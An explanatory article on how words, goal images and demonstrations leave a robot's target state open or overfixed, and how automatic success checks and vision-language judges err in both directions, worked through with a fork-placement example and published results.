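# How language, goal images and demonstrations each fix or leave open a robot's target state

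## What a target state is and what a success check does with it

People usually convey the result they want from a robot, such as a set table or a clear floor, in one of three ways: an instruction in words, a goal image (a picture of the scene as it should look at the end), or a demonstration (a recording of someone carrying out the task from the starting state to the final state). A person or a program then has to judge from the result whether the task is done, and the form of the goal affects that judgment. A common summary holds that words leave too much open, pictures fix too much, and demonstrations do not show which details matter. Testing that summary requires exact definitions of "too much" and "too little", which depend on what the target is.

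### The target as a set of states

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a broad class of jobs in which a robot brings a physical environment into a specified state, from loading a dishwasher to packing orders in a warehouse. It represents a scene by the pose of every rigid part, using three numbers for position and three for orientation. The state space S contains every combination of such poses, including the starting state, s0. The target is the acceptable set, S*, which contains every final state that the person who set the task would count as done. The robot succeeds by reaching any member of this set. The description omits speeds, weights and friction, and it puts no conditions on the route the robot takes. It also excludes jobs that transform the objects themselves, such as chopping onions or folding towels.

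The robot receives a goal specification g instead of S* itself. Batra and colleagues write this as g = φ(s0, S*), where the function φ takes the starting state s0 and the acceptable set S* and returns something the robot can use. The robot must then get from s0 to some state in S* using only g and its own sensors. In a simulator, the designer of the experiment usually has S* itself, often as a list of yes-or-no tests in code that must all pass, and can use it to score the robot. This may be infeasible on real hardware.

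Inverting φ is difficult because g alone does not determine S*. Two users with different acceptable sets can say the same sentence or take the same photograph.

The framework lists five kinds of goal. A geometric goal gives coordinates or a movement for each object. An image goal shows the finished scene, and a video can extend it. A language goal describes the scene in words. For an experience goal, the robot spends time in the finished scene and later has to restore it, as when a household robot that knows the clean kitchen must make it "like it was before". A predicate goal is a formal statement such as on(plate1, table1), which suits programs better than people. Batra and colleagues note that both image and language goals can be underspecified, because some objects may be out of view in an image and several states may satisfy a sentence.

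Demonstrations are not on the list, and they fit the scheme awkwardly. A recording contains one final state and the route the demonstrator chose to reach it, but S* does not depend on the route. Anyone who infers a goal from a demonstration therefore has to separate the final state from the route.

### Four table settings

One small example will serve for all three forms. A fork lies crosswise to the right of a plate. A mug and the robot's arm are also in view. The user wants the fork on the left of the plate, 2 to 6 cm from the rim and within 15 degrees of pointing away from the diner. Plate, mug and arm may be anywhere. The user also has a photograph of one scene that meets these wishes, with the fork 4 cm from the rim. Suppose the robot could leave the table in any of four final states:

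| State | Fork | Plate, mug and arm | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the user wishes | Mug and arm not where the photograph shows them | Done |
| 2 | Left of the plate, but 25 cm away and crosswise | As in the photograph | Not done |
| 3 | Never moved: right of the plate, crosswise | As in the photograph | Not done |
| 4 | As the user wishes, beside the plate | Plate 30 cm further from the diner than in the photograph; mug and arm as in the photograph | Done |

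The two failures differ from the photograph only in the fork, and each of the two successes differs from it in some way the user does not care about.

### What a check adds to a specification

A success check C is a procedure, human or automatic, that takes a goal specification and a final state and answers done or not done. Its accepted set is

A(g, C) = {s in S : C(g, s) = done}.

Both arguments of A are needed to determine the accepted set. A sentence or a photograph has no accepted set until a check determines which states satisfy it.

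*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which introduced a method for training a robot on many goals at once, pairs every goal g with a function f_g that returns 1 for the states that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. If the goal is an exact state, f_g(s) is 1 only where s = g. If the states are points in a plane and the goal is a value for the x coordinate, f_g is 1 at every point with that x, whatever its y. A therefore equals S* by definition, and nobody has to interpret the goal. The instruction "put the fork to the left of the plate" comes without such a function, so somebody has to supply one.

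A test in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. The researchers gave 27 automatic evaluators the instructions and recordings of real robot runs. The recordings included 34 failed runs in which the robot made the right sort of motion without the required effect, or broke a condition of the instruction, for instance by using the wrong destination. The researchers counted how many of these failures scored at least as high as the median completed run of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, a model trained to grade robot runs, and 72% for VLAC-8B, another trained model. If that median were the threshold for "done", the same instructions would have very different accepted sets under the two models.

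The same model can judge a robot's progress differently depending on how it is asked. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, whether a task was advancing or losing ground from one second to the next. When they showed it two neighbouring images at a time, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. When they showed it the whole sequence and asked for a completion score at each moment, it caught only 24%, but 74% of those it reported were real. The model, the instruction and the recording were the same in both cases, though the whole sequence also gave the model more context. These are judgments of change during a run, not of a final state. Liang and colleagues conclude that the way of asking is part of the evaluator.

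A real check seldom has access to s and works from camera images instead. If two states produce the same image, a check that uses only that image has to give both the same answer, even if the user would accept only one of them. Over a third of the single camera views in Liang and colleagues' benchmark gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. None of the evaluators they tested had a way to report that evidence was missing.

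### Fixed features, open features and tolerance

For a given check and specification, a feature of the scene is fixed if changing it alone can turn the check's answer from done to not done, and open otherwise. A fixed feature's tolerance is how far it can be from its target value before the answer changes. In the example with points in a plane, x is fixed with zero tolerance and y is open. The person using the fork fixes which side of the plate it goes on, its distance from the rim (4 cm, plus or minus 2 cm) and its angle (plus or minus 15 degrees), and leaves the positions of the plate, mug and arm open.

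Batra and colleagues propose a separate tolerance threshold for each object, because a book may go anywhere on a table, while a flower has to end up inside a narrow vase. They then report the share of objects that pass, provided the robot has done no harm elsewhere. The simplest test of harm requires every other object to stay where it was. That test would be wrong for the fork, since this user does not mind where the plate and mug end up, but they allow designers to adjust the test for each object.

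A success check has to measure the right features before its tolerance can help. Suppose a check compares the fork's position on the table with its position in the photograph and ignores its angle. In State 4 the fork has moved with the plate and lies about 30 cm from the photographed position. In State 2 it lies about 21 cm from that position, and 25 cm from the plate's rim instead of 4 cm. Any tolerance wide enough to accept State 4 therefore accepts State 2 as well. Testing the angle would reject State 2, but not a straight fork 25 cm from the rim. The user cares about the distance between fork and plate, and no threshold on table coordinates can replace that measurement once the plate is free to move. Batra and colleagues point out that absolute coordinates work surprisingly often in scenes with few objects, because a cup, for example, may only be able to reach the right height by standing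 on its saucer. For the remaining cases they suggest testing the relative pose of two objects.

### Errors in both directions

A wrong acceptance is a state in A but outside S*, and a wrong rejection is a state in S* but outside A. When a check tests a single feature with an adjustable tolerance, its settings fall on one scale from strict to loose, because widening the tolerance can only add states to A. Checks on several features don't fit on one scale, because a check can be too loose about one feature and too strict about another.

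Suppose a check tests only whether the plate, mug and arm are where the photograph shows them. It accepts States 2 and 3 and rejects States 1 and 4, so it is wrong about all four. It underdetermines the goal because it leaves the fork open, and overconstrains it because it fixes three things the user leaves open. Nobody would build this check on purpose, but comparing whole pictures can come close to it.

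Success checks on working robots also make both errors, accepting failures and rejecting successes. In *ATLAS*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed software that has a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, pick objects off the floor and check after each attempt whether it is holding anything. They replayed the check on 103 attempts and compared its results with labels based on later camera frames, including the robot's next view of the spot where the object had been. The check accepted 30 of the 72 attempts that ended with an empty hand and rejected 9 of the 31 that ended with the object in hand. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5) then rewrote the check after viewing frames from earlier attempts. The new version accepted 10 of the 72 failed attempts and rejected 14 of the 31 successful ones.

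Total errors fell from 39 to 24, but wrong rejections rose. Ren and colleagues had reason to accept this trade-off, because a wrong acceptance ends a trial that has failed, while a wrong rejection leads to one more try. A statistical classifier that they fitted to the earlier attempts made 26 errors, of which 5 were wrong acceptances and 21 were wrong rejections. The classifier and the rewritten check would look interchangeable on accuracy alone, but the classifier sent the robot back for two thirds of the objects it was already holding.

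*Guardian* (2025) describes a failure detector built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. The detector recognised 91% of successful runs and 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress, as in State 3. It was weakest on failures that only the details of the final state reveal, catching 61% of those in which the robot moved the right object but left it in a wrong state or place, as in State 2.

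### Reaching the goal and recognising it

Robotics papers often report a single success rate, which can measure either how often the final state lay in S* or how often it lay in A. The rate for A minus the rate for S* equals the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, each counted over all attempts, so the two kinds of error offset each other.

The humanoid actually held the object in 31 of 103 attempts (30%). The original check would have counted 52 successes (50%), and the rewritten check would have counted 27 (26%). Although the rewritten check's total is close to the true one, it misjudged 24 individual attempts. Such a check might be adequate for comparing two robots, but it is much less reliable than its total suggests for deciding whether this robot should try again now.

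Confusing the questions also harms training. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that large collections of robot recordings depend on success labels, which generally come from the robot's own detector or a scripted test at the end of the run. When a failed run passes the test, its recording enters the collection as a good example, and the policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions, learns to imitate it.

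Measuring either kind of error requires an independent way to determine S*, which in practice mostly means asking a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, calls the human verdict the label closest to the intended task, but notes that it is expensive and can be inconsistent. Hand-written rules are cheap to run, but they are only as credible as the match between their criteria and the task. The same applies in simulators, where the S* that a designer writes in code is exact but may still differ from what a person would accept.

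### What automatic checks take as input today

Most automatic success checks now start from a goal stated in words. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. Such an estimate gives more detail than a success check needs, and it becomes a success check once someone sets the score above which the task counts as done. The survey cites 23 works for goals in language, seven for goal images, six for demonstrations, and five for structured goals such as predicates or program code, with some works in more than one category. Most of the 114 methods in Liang and colleagues' inventory also take a description of the task, and few take a goal image or a reference recording.

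Zhang and colleagues attribute the popularity of language to its convenience. Sentences are easy to encode, work with existing language and vision-language models, and are often good enough for simple tasks, but they can leave physical details unspecified as tasks grow longer. Goal images and demonstrations specify more of those details, but someone usually has to produce them by hand, and the resulting scores can change with the camera angle, the objects' appearance or the scene's layout. Structured goals are the most precise, but they need direct access to the objects' positions and states, which simulators provide but is usually unavailable in real settings such as kitchens.

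## What an instruction in words settles and what it leaves open

A sentence mentions only a few features of a scene. "Put the fork to the left of the plate" names two objects and a relation between them, and whoever judges the result must decide everything else. Even "to the left of" is not fully definite.

### What a sentence can leave open

A noun may fit several objects. If two forks lie on the table, a check that accepts either fork has a larger accepted set than one that looks for a particular fork. An instruction often leaves place and orientation open too. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) shows four arrangements of coloured blocks that all satisfy the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L is in a different place each time and can point in different directions, and the positions of the blue blocks,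 which the instruction does not mention, also vary.

Words for spatial relations have no exact boundaries. When Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a test for "above" in their simulated grid world, they had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is above one in the bottom left corner. They chose to count only the square immediately above, a choice they described as arbitrary.

Human judgments are just as gradual. When psychologists ask people to rate how well "above" describes a picture, the ratings are highest when one object is straight above the other and fall as the upper object moves to the side or further away. A common model divides the space into a good region along the ideal direction, an acceptable region up to 90 degrees from it, and a bad region beyond that. Critics of the model add that nearby objects, the speaker's viewpoint and how people use the objects also affect the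 judgment.

A success check has to turn these gradual ratings into a yes or no. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on placement tasks and counted an object as left of another if it lay within a 45-degree cone. An object 60 degrees off the ideal direction fails that test but is still in the psychologists' acceptable region.

"Left" also depends on whose left is meant. Abbas and colleagues used the robot's. If a robot faces the diner across the table, its left is the diner's right, so a check that used the robot's left for the fork instruction would accept only State 3, when it should accept only States 1 and 4.

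The fork sentence contains nothing about distance, angle or the mug. The user in the example does not care where the mug ends up. Another user could say the same sentence and be annoyed to find the mug on the floor, but would probably not think to mention the mug beforehand.

Most instructions also leave open how long the result has to last. Abbas and colleagues let each attempt run for its full 20 to 40 seconds and counted a placement as stable if the object stayed in place, at rest and out of the gripper, for one second. Robots often did what the instruction described and then undid it. They achieved a stable placement at some point in 43.2% of attempts, but only 21.8% of attempts still had one in the final second.

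Finally, a relation between two objects can come true because the robot moved the object that the instruction implied should stay put. In one attempt at putting a cube behind a bowl, the robot moved the bowl forward and the check accepted the result. Whether the check should have accepted it depends on the user. The diner in the example would be happy if the robot slid the plate to the other side of the fork, provided the distance and angle were right, but someone who had already arranged glasses around the plate would not. The verb "put" suggests that the fork should move, but a check can only use that hint if it compares the final state with the starting state. This comparison would also show whether the requested relation already held at the start, as it did in 216 of the 864 attempts.

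### The fork instruction applied to the four states

Suppose a check tests only whether the fork is to the left of the plate as the diner sees it. It treats the features of the scene as follows:

| Feature | User | Check based on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the plate | Fixed | Fixed |
| Distance from the rim | Fixed, 2 to 6 cm | Open |
| Angle of the fork | Fixed, within 15 degrees | Open |
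| Positions of plate, mug and arm | Open | Open |

The check accepts States 1, 2 and 4 and rejects State 3. Its only error is accepting State 2, where the fork lies crosswise and 25 cm from the plate. The number of errors depends on which states we list, and listing ten more careless placements on the left would add ten more errors.

However, those errors are all wrong acceptances if the user also insists on every condition that the check tests, because S* then lies entirely inside A. In this precise sense, language specifies too little. This no longer holds when the check interprets a word more narrowly than the user meant it, for example by taking "left" to mean the robot's left or by reading "above" strictly, because the same sentence then produces wrong rejections too.

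### Actions, outcomes and purposes

The fork sentence states an action and its result. A speaker could also state just the result ("the fork should be to the left of the plate") or just a purpose ("I'd like to sit down and eat"). Checking the final state requires only the result, so the speaker can leave out the action. The check is much harder when the speaker gives only a purpose, because someone has to work out which final states would serve it.

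In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied which of these forms people choose. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Fifty college students with no robotics experience each watched 15 simulated demonstrations and wrote how they would ask another person for help with the same job, which gave 750 instructions.

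To measure what the instructions contained, Xu and Wu divided each task into events, such as moving one object to one place. Each event has three components: an action, an object, and a destination or resulting state. A task with K events therefore has 3K components, and two ratios describe how many of them an instruction supplies:

- coverage = components that the instruction expresses in any form / 3K
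- groundedness = components that the instruction names directly / 3K

"The yellow fruit" counts towards coverage but not groundedness, because the listener has to look at the scene to know that it means the banana. A third ratio, decomposition, is the number of manipulations the instruction lists separately, divided by K.

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
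| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Instructions grew much more slowly than the tasks did. People kept most of the content but increasingly relied on the listener to find the objects and work out the separate steps.

These figures overstate how much information a success check would lack. Coverage counts the action, which a check on the final state does not need. Someone who states only the results of a three-event task supplies six of the nine components, a coverage of 0.67, but still gives the check every object and destination. The observed average of 0.74 is higher, so missing verbs could account for much of the decline. Decomposition matters even less, since "All the black objects should be in the bin" gives a clear test without listing anything separately.

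Instructions leave out more about the final state when the task has an obvious purpose, such as clearing away toys. In those tasks, 55% of instructions stated only an intent or preference. When a simple rule covered the whole task, 58% stated the outcome. People seem to adapt how they phrase instructions to the task, and only some of their shortcuts remove information about the final state.

The ratios also don't measure how precisely a speaker specifies the destination. The fork sentence names an action, an object and a destination, so its coverage is 1, but State 2 still satisfies it. The students had also inferred the goal from a video, so they had no tolerances of their own to leave out. The study is good evidence about which parts of a task people mention, but it provides little evidence about distances and angles.

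### What the missing information costs a policy

Xu and Wu then tested how well policies cope with incomplete instructions. They had a language model write variants of the instructions for 120 simulated tasks and ran each variant ten times. The strongest policy they tested was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence:

| Content of the instruction | Success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination named directly | 38.0% | |
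| Objects and destinations described through the scene | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Outcome only | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Objects and destinations missing | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Intent only | 22.8% | 15.2 |

This pattern fits the distinction between outcomes and purposes. A policy can usually infer the action from a stated outcome, but it has to work out the goal first when the instruction states a purpose. Two other policies showed the same pattern.

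These figures measure policies, though, not success checks. The simulator applied the same coded test to every attempt at a task, regardless of the instruction, so the accepted set stayed the same. The loss of 15.2 points is the drop in how often the robot reached that set, and it does not measure how often a check that had only the vague instruction would have misjudged the result. Even with full instructions the policy failed 62% of the time, and missing information cannot explain those failures.

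### Turning a sentence into a verdict

Outside a simulator there is usually no coded test, and a common substitute is to ask a vision-language model whether the robot carried out the instruction. Such a model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. The designer can read off the probability of "true" or "yes" without having the model write an answer, and then choose a threshold θ:

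C(g, recording) = done if p("true" | recording, g) ≥ θ.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used this method with general-purpose models that had no extra training for it. They show the model a recording, state that it shows a robot completing the named task, and ask whether the statement is true. They also tried measuring the probability the model assigned to the words of the instruction itself, but this worked less well. They suspect that the model assigns higher probability to the names of visible objects, so "peel the apple" gets a high score as soon as an apple is in view.

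To separate successes from failures, Chen and colleagues added two scores, after putting them on a common scale using each score's average and spread across all the recordings in the test. For the first score, the model judges a series of clips that all start at the beginning of the recording, each a little longer than the last. The score is how much the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" rises from the first three clips to the last three. The second score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" for the whole recording.

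The test contained 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. Its main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every success outscores every failure. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 0.965, so it ordered about 680 of the 19,350 possible success-failure pairs wrongly. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.939, slightly above the 0.930 of Robometer-4B, a model trained to judge robots.

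This is a strong result about ranking, but a ranking doesn't define an accepted set until someone chooses a threshold. The obvious choice, 50% on the raw probability of "True", might have rejected many of the successes. When Chen and colleagues paired successful recordings with their correct instructions, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%. With instructions from other tasks it was −5.04, or about 0.6%, so the model clearly responded to the instruction. The combined score's scale also depends on the other recordings in the test, so anyone judging a single new attempt would have to fix the scale in advance.

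The benchmark keeps its successful and failed recordings for this robot in two collections that share only six tasks, so most of the pairs probably compare a success at one task with a failure at another. Telling those apart is easier than telling State 1 from State 2, where the instruction is the same and the fork is on the correct side in both. Chen and colleagues warn that the scores may be noisy for tasks that need precise alignment or fine spatial reasoning.

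### Good scores and borderline cases

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a project separate from TOPReward, does set a threshold. Its 27-billion-parameter model receives the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and, where available, a final frame from each additional camera. It converts the scores for "true" and "false" into a probability and outputs "success" at 0.5 or above. Chen reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. This was 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot in the training data, but 78.2% on 459 attempts from settings outside that training, with the same threshold. The model that Chen started from scored 79.4% on those 459 attempts, so the robot training had not improved the check in unfamiliar settings.

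A third test used 200 videos from the robotics community, which one person labelled. RoboJev was right about 126 of the 135 videos with a clear outcome, or 93.3%. Chen left the other 65 out of the score because they were ambiguous. An outcome can be ambiguous because the camera missed the decisive moment, or because the instruction doesn't say whether such a result counts, which a better camera would not fix. For the community videos in the training data, Chen kept only those that larger models had judged a success or a failure with at least 90% confidence. Both the training and the score therefore concentrate on cases where the answer is fairly obvious.

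Leaving out ambiguous cases is reasonable, since there is no agreed answer to score them against. But the 93.3% accuracy then covers only unambiguous community videos, and it doesn't measure how the instruction applies to a borderline result.

Even near-perfect agreement with the labels would not show that the words had settled such cases. In a grid world, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a check on pairs of instructions and finished scenes, and used it to train a policy. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of attempts according to the researchers' own coded test. The check had evidently learned that "above" means the adjacent square, but it learned this from examples that followed the researchers' arbitrary choice. If they had chosen a looser meaning, the same word would have had a larger accepted set, and the agreement might have been just as high.

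### How the choice of failures places the boundary

A model that learns to judge success needs examples of failure, but large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by keeping the recording and changing the instruction. One model describes a successful recording in detail, a language model proposes other instructions that the recording would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final check removes examples with unsuitable labels. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at placing the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. *RoboReward* also cuts successful recordings short and keeps the original instruction, which produces attempts that stop before the task is finished.

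Each example has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met), where 4 means that the final state misses a single minor requirement. The added failures made the 4-billion-parameter model's scores much more accurate on a test set that people had verified. Its average error was 0.845 after training on all the data, 1.075 when only the shortened recordings were left out, and 1.450 without any of the added failures. The added examples made little difference on attempts from RoboArena, a collection that already contains real failures. The error there was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without.

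The kind of failure determines what the model can learn about the boundary. If a recording shows the robot leaving the fork to the left of the plate, changing the instruction to "put the fork on the plate" or "put the spoon to the left of the plate" teaches the model to attend to the relation and the object. Cutting the recording short teaches it that a fork still in the gripper does not count. None of these examples teaches it that 25 cm is too far. A new instruction that mentioned distance could, but the model cannot learn this limit from the original instruction, because Lee and colleagues gave every demonstration from their largest source the full score of 5. If a demonstrator had put the fork 25 cm away, the model would have learned to accept State 2. They also discarded ambiguous examples, which makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the cases that would show where the boundary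 lies.

Examples like the pepper recordings can leave a check too lenient about details they never vary. Bahdanau and colleagues had the opposite problem, in which successes mislabelled as failures push the check towards wrong rejections. They used the scenes that their policy produced during training as failures, but as the policy improved, more and more of these scenes were successes. Treating them as failures made the check worse, which in turn made the policy worse. The best remedy they found was to discard the 75% of scenes that the check rated most likely to be successes and learn only from the rest. When they discarded fewer, training started faster but performance later declined.

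### The same goal in different words

If an instruction's meaning alone determined the target, two instructions with the same meaning would lead to the same results. Abbas and colleagues tested this with three world-action models, which are policies that predict future camera images along with the robot's movements. For example, they instructed the robot to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a raisin box, or so that the box was to the left of the bottle. Both versions describe the same arrangement and name the same object to move. They ran both versions from identical starting positions, for 12 goals in four scenes.

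The robots reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points less often, on average, with the second wording, which started from the other object. The gap was much larger for the mustard bottle, with 20 successes in 24 attempts with the first wording and 2 in 24 with the second. For the cube behind the bowl, the second wording worked better. One policy succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts with it and in none with the first, although in at least one of those 7 the policy had moved the bowl instead of the cube.

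As in Xu and Wu's experiment, Abbas and colleagues scored all the attempts with a single coded test, so these differences come from the policies. They also tested language models separately, asking which object should move, which was the reference object, and what the final relation should be. Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly for all ten goals with the first wording but for only four with the second. In all six errors it reversed the relation, for example by reading "right" as "left". The larger Qwen3-VL-8B made no mistakes with text alone, but its accuracy on the second wording fell to about 90% when it was also given the scene.

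These errors matter for success checks because the checks often use the same models. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B in TOPReward, and Lee and colleagues built their smaller judge from Qwen3-VL-4B. Abbas and colleagues did not test that judge, and further training may have changed how it processes such sentences. But if a check reversed the relation, it would accept the fork on the right of the plate and reject it on the left. Rewording the instruction would then have changed the accepted set even though the user wanted the same result.

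The text around the instruction can matter too. Chen and colleagues found that putting their prompt in the standard chat format made Qwen3-VL-8B much worse at tracking progress. The correlation between its scores and the order of the frames fell from 0.945 to 0.500.

### Exact numbers and deliberate vagueness

An instruction in words can specify a target precisely. In *Text-to-3D Policy*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on instructions that give a target location, a displacement or how far to open a door. The target did not appear in the robot's view of the scene, so only the words could convey it. The tests used values that had not occurred in training.

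This is difficult for policies. In a preliminary experiment on reaching for a target, a policy succeeded about 55% of the time when the target was visible, with or without the instruction. With the instruction alone, it succeeded 12.7% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that two instructions that differ by a few centimetres share nearly all their words, so a language model can give them almost the same embedding. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the language model to match individual words with the parts of a movement they affect. Across five simulated tasks, average success was 50.3%, compared with 36.1% for a method that matches only whole sentences to whole movements. On a real arm that placed a pill bottle and a stapler, it was 65.0%, compared with 47.5%. All the instructions followed fixed templates, so the results may not carry over to freely worded instructions.

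The numbers in these sentences give a target value but no tolerance. The researchers set the tolerances: 2.5 cm for reaching, 1 cm for pushing, and 3 cm for the objects on the real robot. A 2 cm error therefore counts as success in reaching but failure in pushing.

A sentence can also state the tolerance: "Put the fork on the diner's left of the plate, 2 to 6 cm from the rim and within 15 degrees of pointing away from the diner." States 1 and 4 satisfy this instruction and States 2 and 3 violate it, as long as the check can measure distances and angles. A vision-language model that cannot tell 6 cm from 10 cm would leave the distance open even though the sentence states it. The sentence has 27 words, about three times the average that Xu and Wu found for a single-event task. People rarely talk like this, so ordinary instructions tend to specify too little, although words can express the missing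 detail.

Leaving a feature open can also be correct. The fork sentence leaves the plate, mug and arm free, as the user wants, without extra words. Other instructions make the freedom explicit. A request to put "any marker" in a cup fixes the kind of object but not which one. If the table held ten markers and the instruction named the red one instead, a check would reject nine results the user would have accepted.

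## What a picture of the finished scene fixes, and what it hides

An instruction leaves a feature open by not mentioning it, but a photograph records a specific state for everything in view. The user's photograph of the table shows where the fork lies, along with the mug, the arm and the shadow under the plate, and it doesn't specify how much any of these may vary. A check that compares the final scene with the photograph therefore needs some way to weight all these details.

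### Comparing pixel by pixel

Let G be the goal image and I the camera's image of the final state, with the brightness of each pixel p on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared pixel distance, and the simplest check based on it, are

d(I, G) = Σ_p (I_p − G_p)²

C(G, I) = done if d(I, G) ≤ ε.

The formula gives every pixel the same weight, so every visible detail is part of the goal. If ε is 0, every detail must match exactly. Raising ε creates one error allowance shared by all the features, rather than freeing any particular one, and each object uses up the allowance in proportion to the number of pixels it changes.

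Suppose an overhead camera sees the table as 64 by 64 pixels, each 2 cm wide. The fork covers 10 pixels, the mug 13, the plate 113 and the arm 400. For simplicity, each pixel that differs from the photograph counts as 1, and nothing overlaps. A displaced object then adds twice its area to the count, once for the pixels it left and once for those it now covers. In State 1, the fork and plate are exactly where the photograph shows them.

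| State | What differs from the photograph | Distance | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mug and arm | 2 × (13 + 400) = 826 | Done |
| 2 | Fork | 2 × 10 = 20 | Not done |
| 3 | Fork | 2 × 10 = 20 | Not done |
| 4 | Plate and fork | 2 × (113 + 10) = 246 | Done |

Any threshold that accepts State 1 or State 4 also accepts States 2 and 3. A threshold of 30 gets all four states wrong. At that setting the fork is an open feature, because moving it alone never produces a difference of more than 20, while the plate and the arm are fixed. The check therefore both underdetermines and overconstrains the goal. At best, it gets two states right, by rejecting all four (a threshold below 20) or accepting all four (826 or more).

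Pixel distance weights features by their area in the image, which may not match their importance. It is also a poor measure of how far an object has moved. The fork is ten pixels long and one pixel wide, so sliding it 2 cm further from the rim, which the user allows, changes 20 pixels and gives the same pixel distance as leaving it on the wrong side of the plate. A lamp that makes every pixel brighter by 0.1 adds 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41, to the pixel distance, twice as much as the misplaced fork does.

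### Choosing which pixels count

In *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), real robots learned to predict video of what their actions would cause, then chose the actions whose predicted outcome was closest to a goal image. When closeness was measured by plain pixel error, the arm and its shadows dominated the comparison, so the robot often matched the arm's position in the goal image and ignored the smaller objects.

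An obvious repair is to leave the arm out, since the robot knows where its arm is. In the example this helps less than one might expect:

| Pixels counted | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 826 | 20 | 20 | 246 |
| Everything except the arm | 26 | 20 | 20 | 246 |
| Fork only | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without the arm, the displaced mug still adds more to the measured difference than the misplaced fork. If we count only the fork, a threshold below 20 gets three states right but still wrongly rejects state 4, because the fork has moved with the plate. The photograph also does not show that only the fork matters, so somebody has to add that information.

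Ebert and colleagues got this information from the user, who clicked on a point on the object and then on that point's destination. The cost function was the expected distance between the two points, so it increased with the object's distance from its destination and didn't depend on the rest of the picture. Marking one point on the fork leaves its angle open, but marking both ends would fix it.

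A goal image could still help the robot keep track of the marked point. A second network matched points in the current image with points in the starting image and, if there was one, the goal image. The system used these matches only at the places the user had marked. On long pushes, the success rate was 66% with this network, 45% with a standard tracker and 20% when the robot relied on its own video predictions. On short pushes, it was 83% with each method. A push succeeded if it ended within about 7.5 cm of the target, which would be too loose for the fork.

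### Perceptual similarity and embeddings

Other remedies keep the whole picture but change how it is compared. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses at each location. Its designers weighted these responses to match human judgments of which images look alike. The measure tolerates small shifts and changes of lighting much better than pixel subtraction. But it averages over all locations, so an arm that covers forty times as many pixels as the fork can still outweigh the fork. Judgments of whether two images look alike also don't measure whether the table is set properly.

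Overall similarity makes more sense when a robot has to reach a place. The whole camera view shifts as the robot moves, so nearly every pixel carries information about the robot's position. The planner released with the Navigation World Model, which predicts what a robot would see along a route, compares its predictions with the goal image partly by using LPIPS, an image-similarity measure. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average route error of 1.11 units for this planner, compared with 1.86 for simply going forward.

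An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes to stand for an image. A check can measure the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, in the hope that the network has learned to represent objects instead of mere areas of colour. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested whether this distance reflects the task. In simulated tasks for a robot arm, they placed the hand and the object independently and computed

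exchange rate = distance when only the hand is 5 cm off / distance when only the object is off target by its success threshold.

The ranges below cover nine tasks, with each task's rate being the median of 30 arrangements.

| Image representation | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 embeddings | About 2 to 14 |
| CLIP embeddings | 1.0 on one task, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

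When the rate is above 1, any threshold loose enough to accept a finished task with the hand 5 cm out of place also accepts an unfinished task with the hand in place and the object just off its target. The same relation holds between states 1 and 2. Embeddings reduce this imbalance but don't remove it.

The networks still encoded the object's position. In DINOv2's features, the parts of the image showing the robot accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance, although they filled only about half the picture. But a linear formula could locate the object from the same features with an error smaller than the success threshold. A check that specified which object to look for could have used the embedding well.

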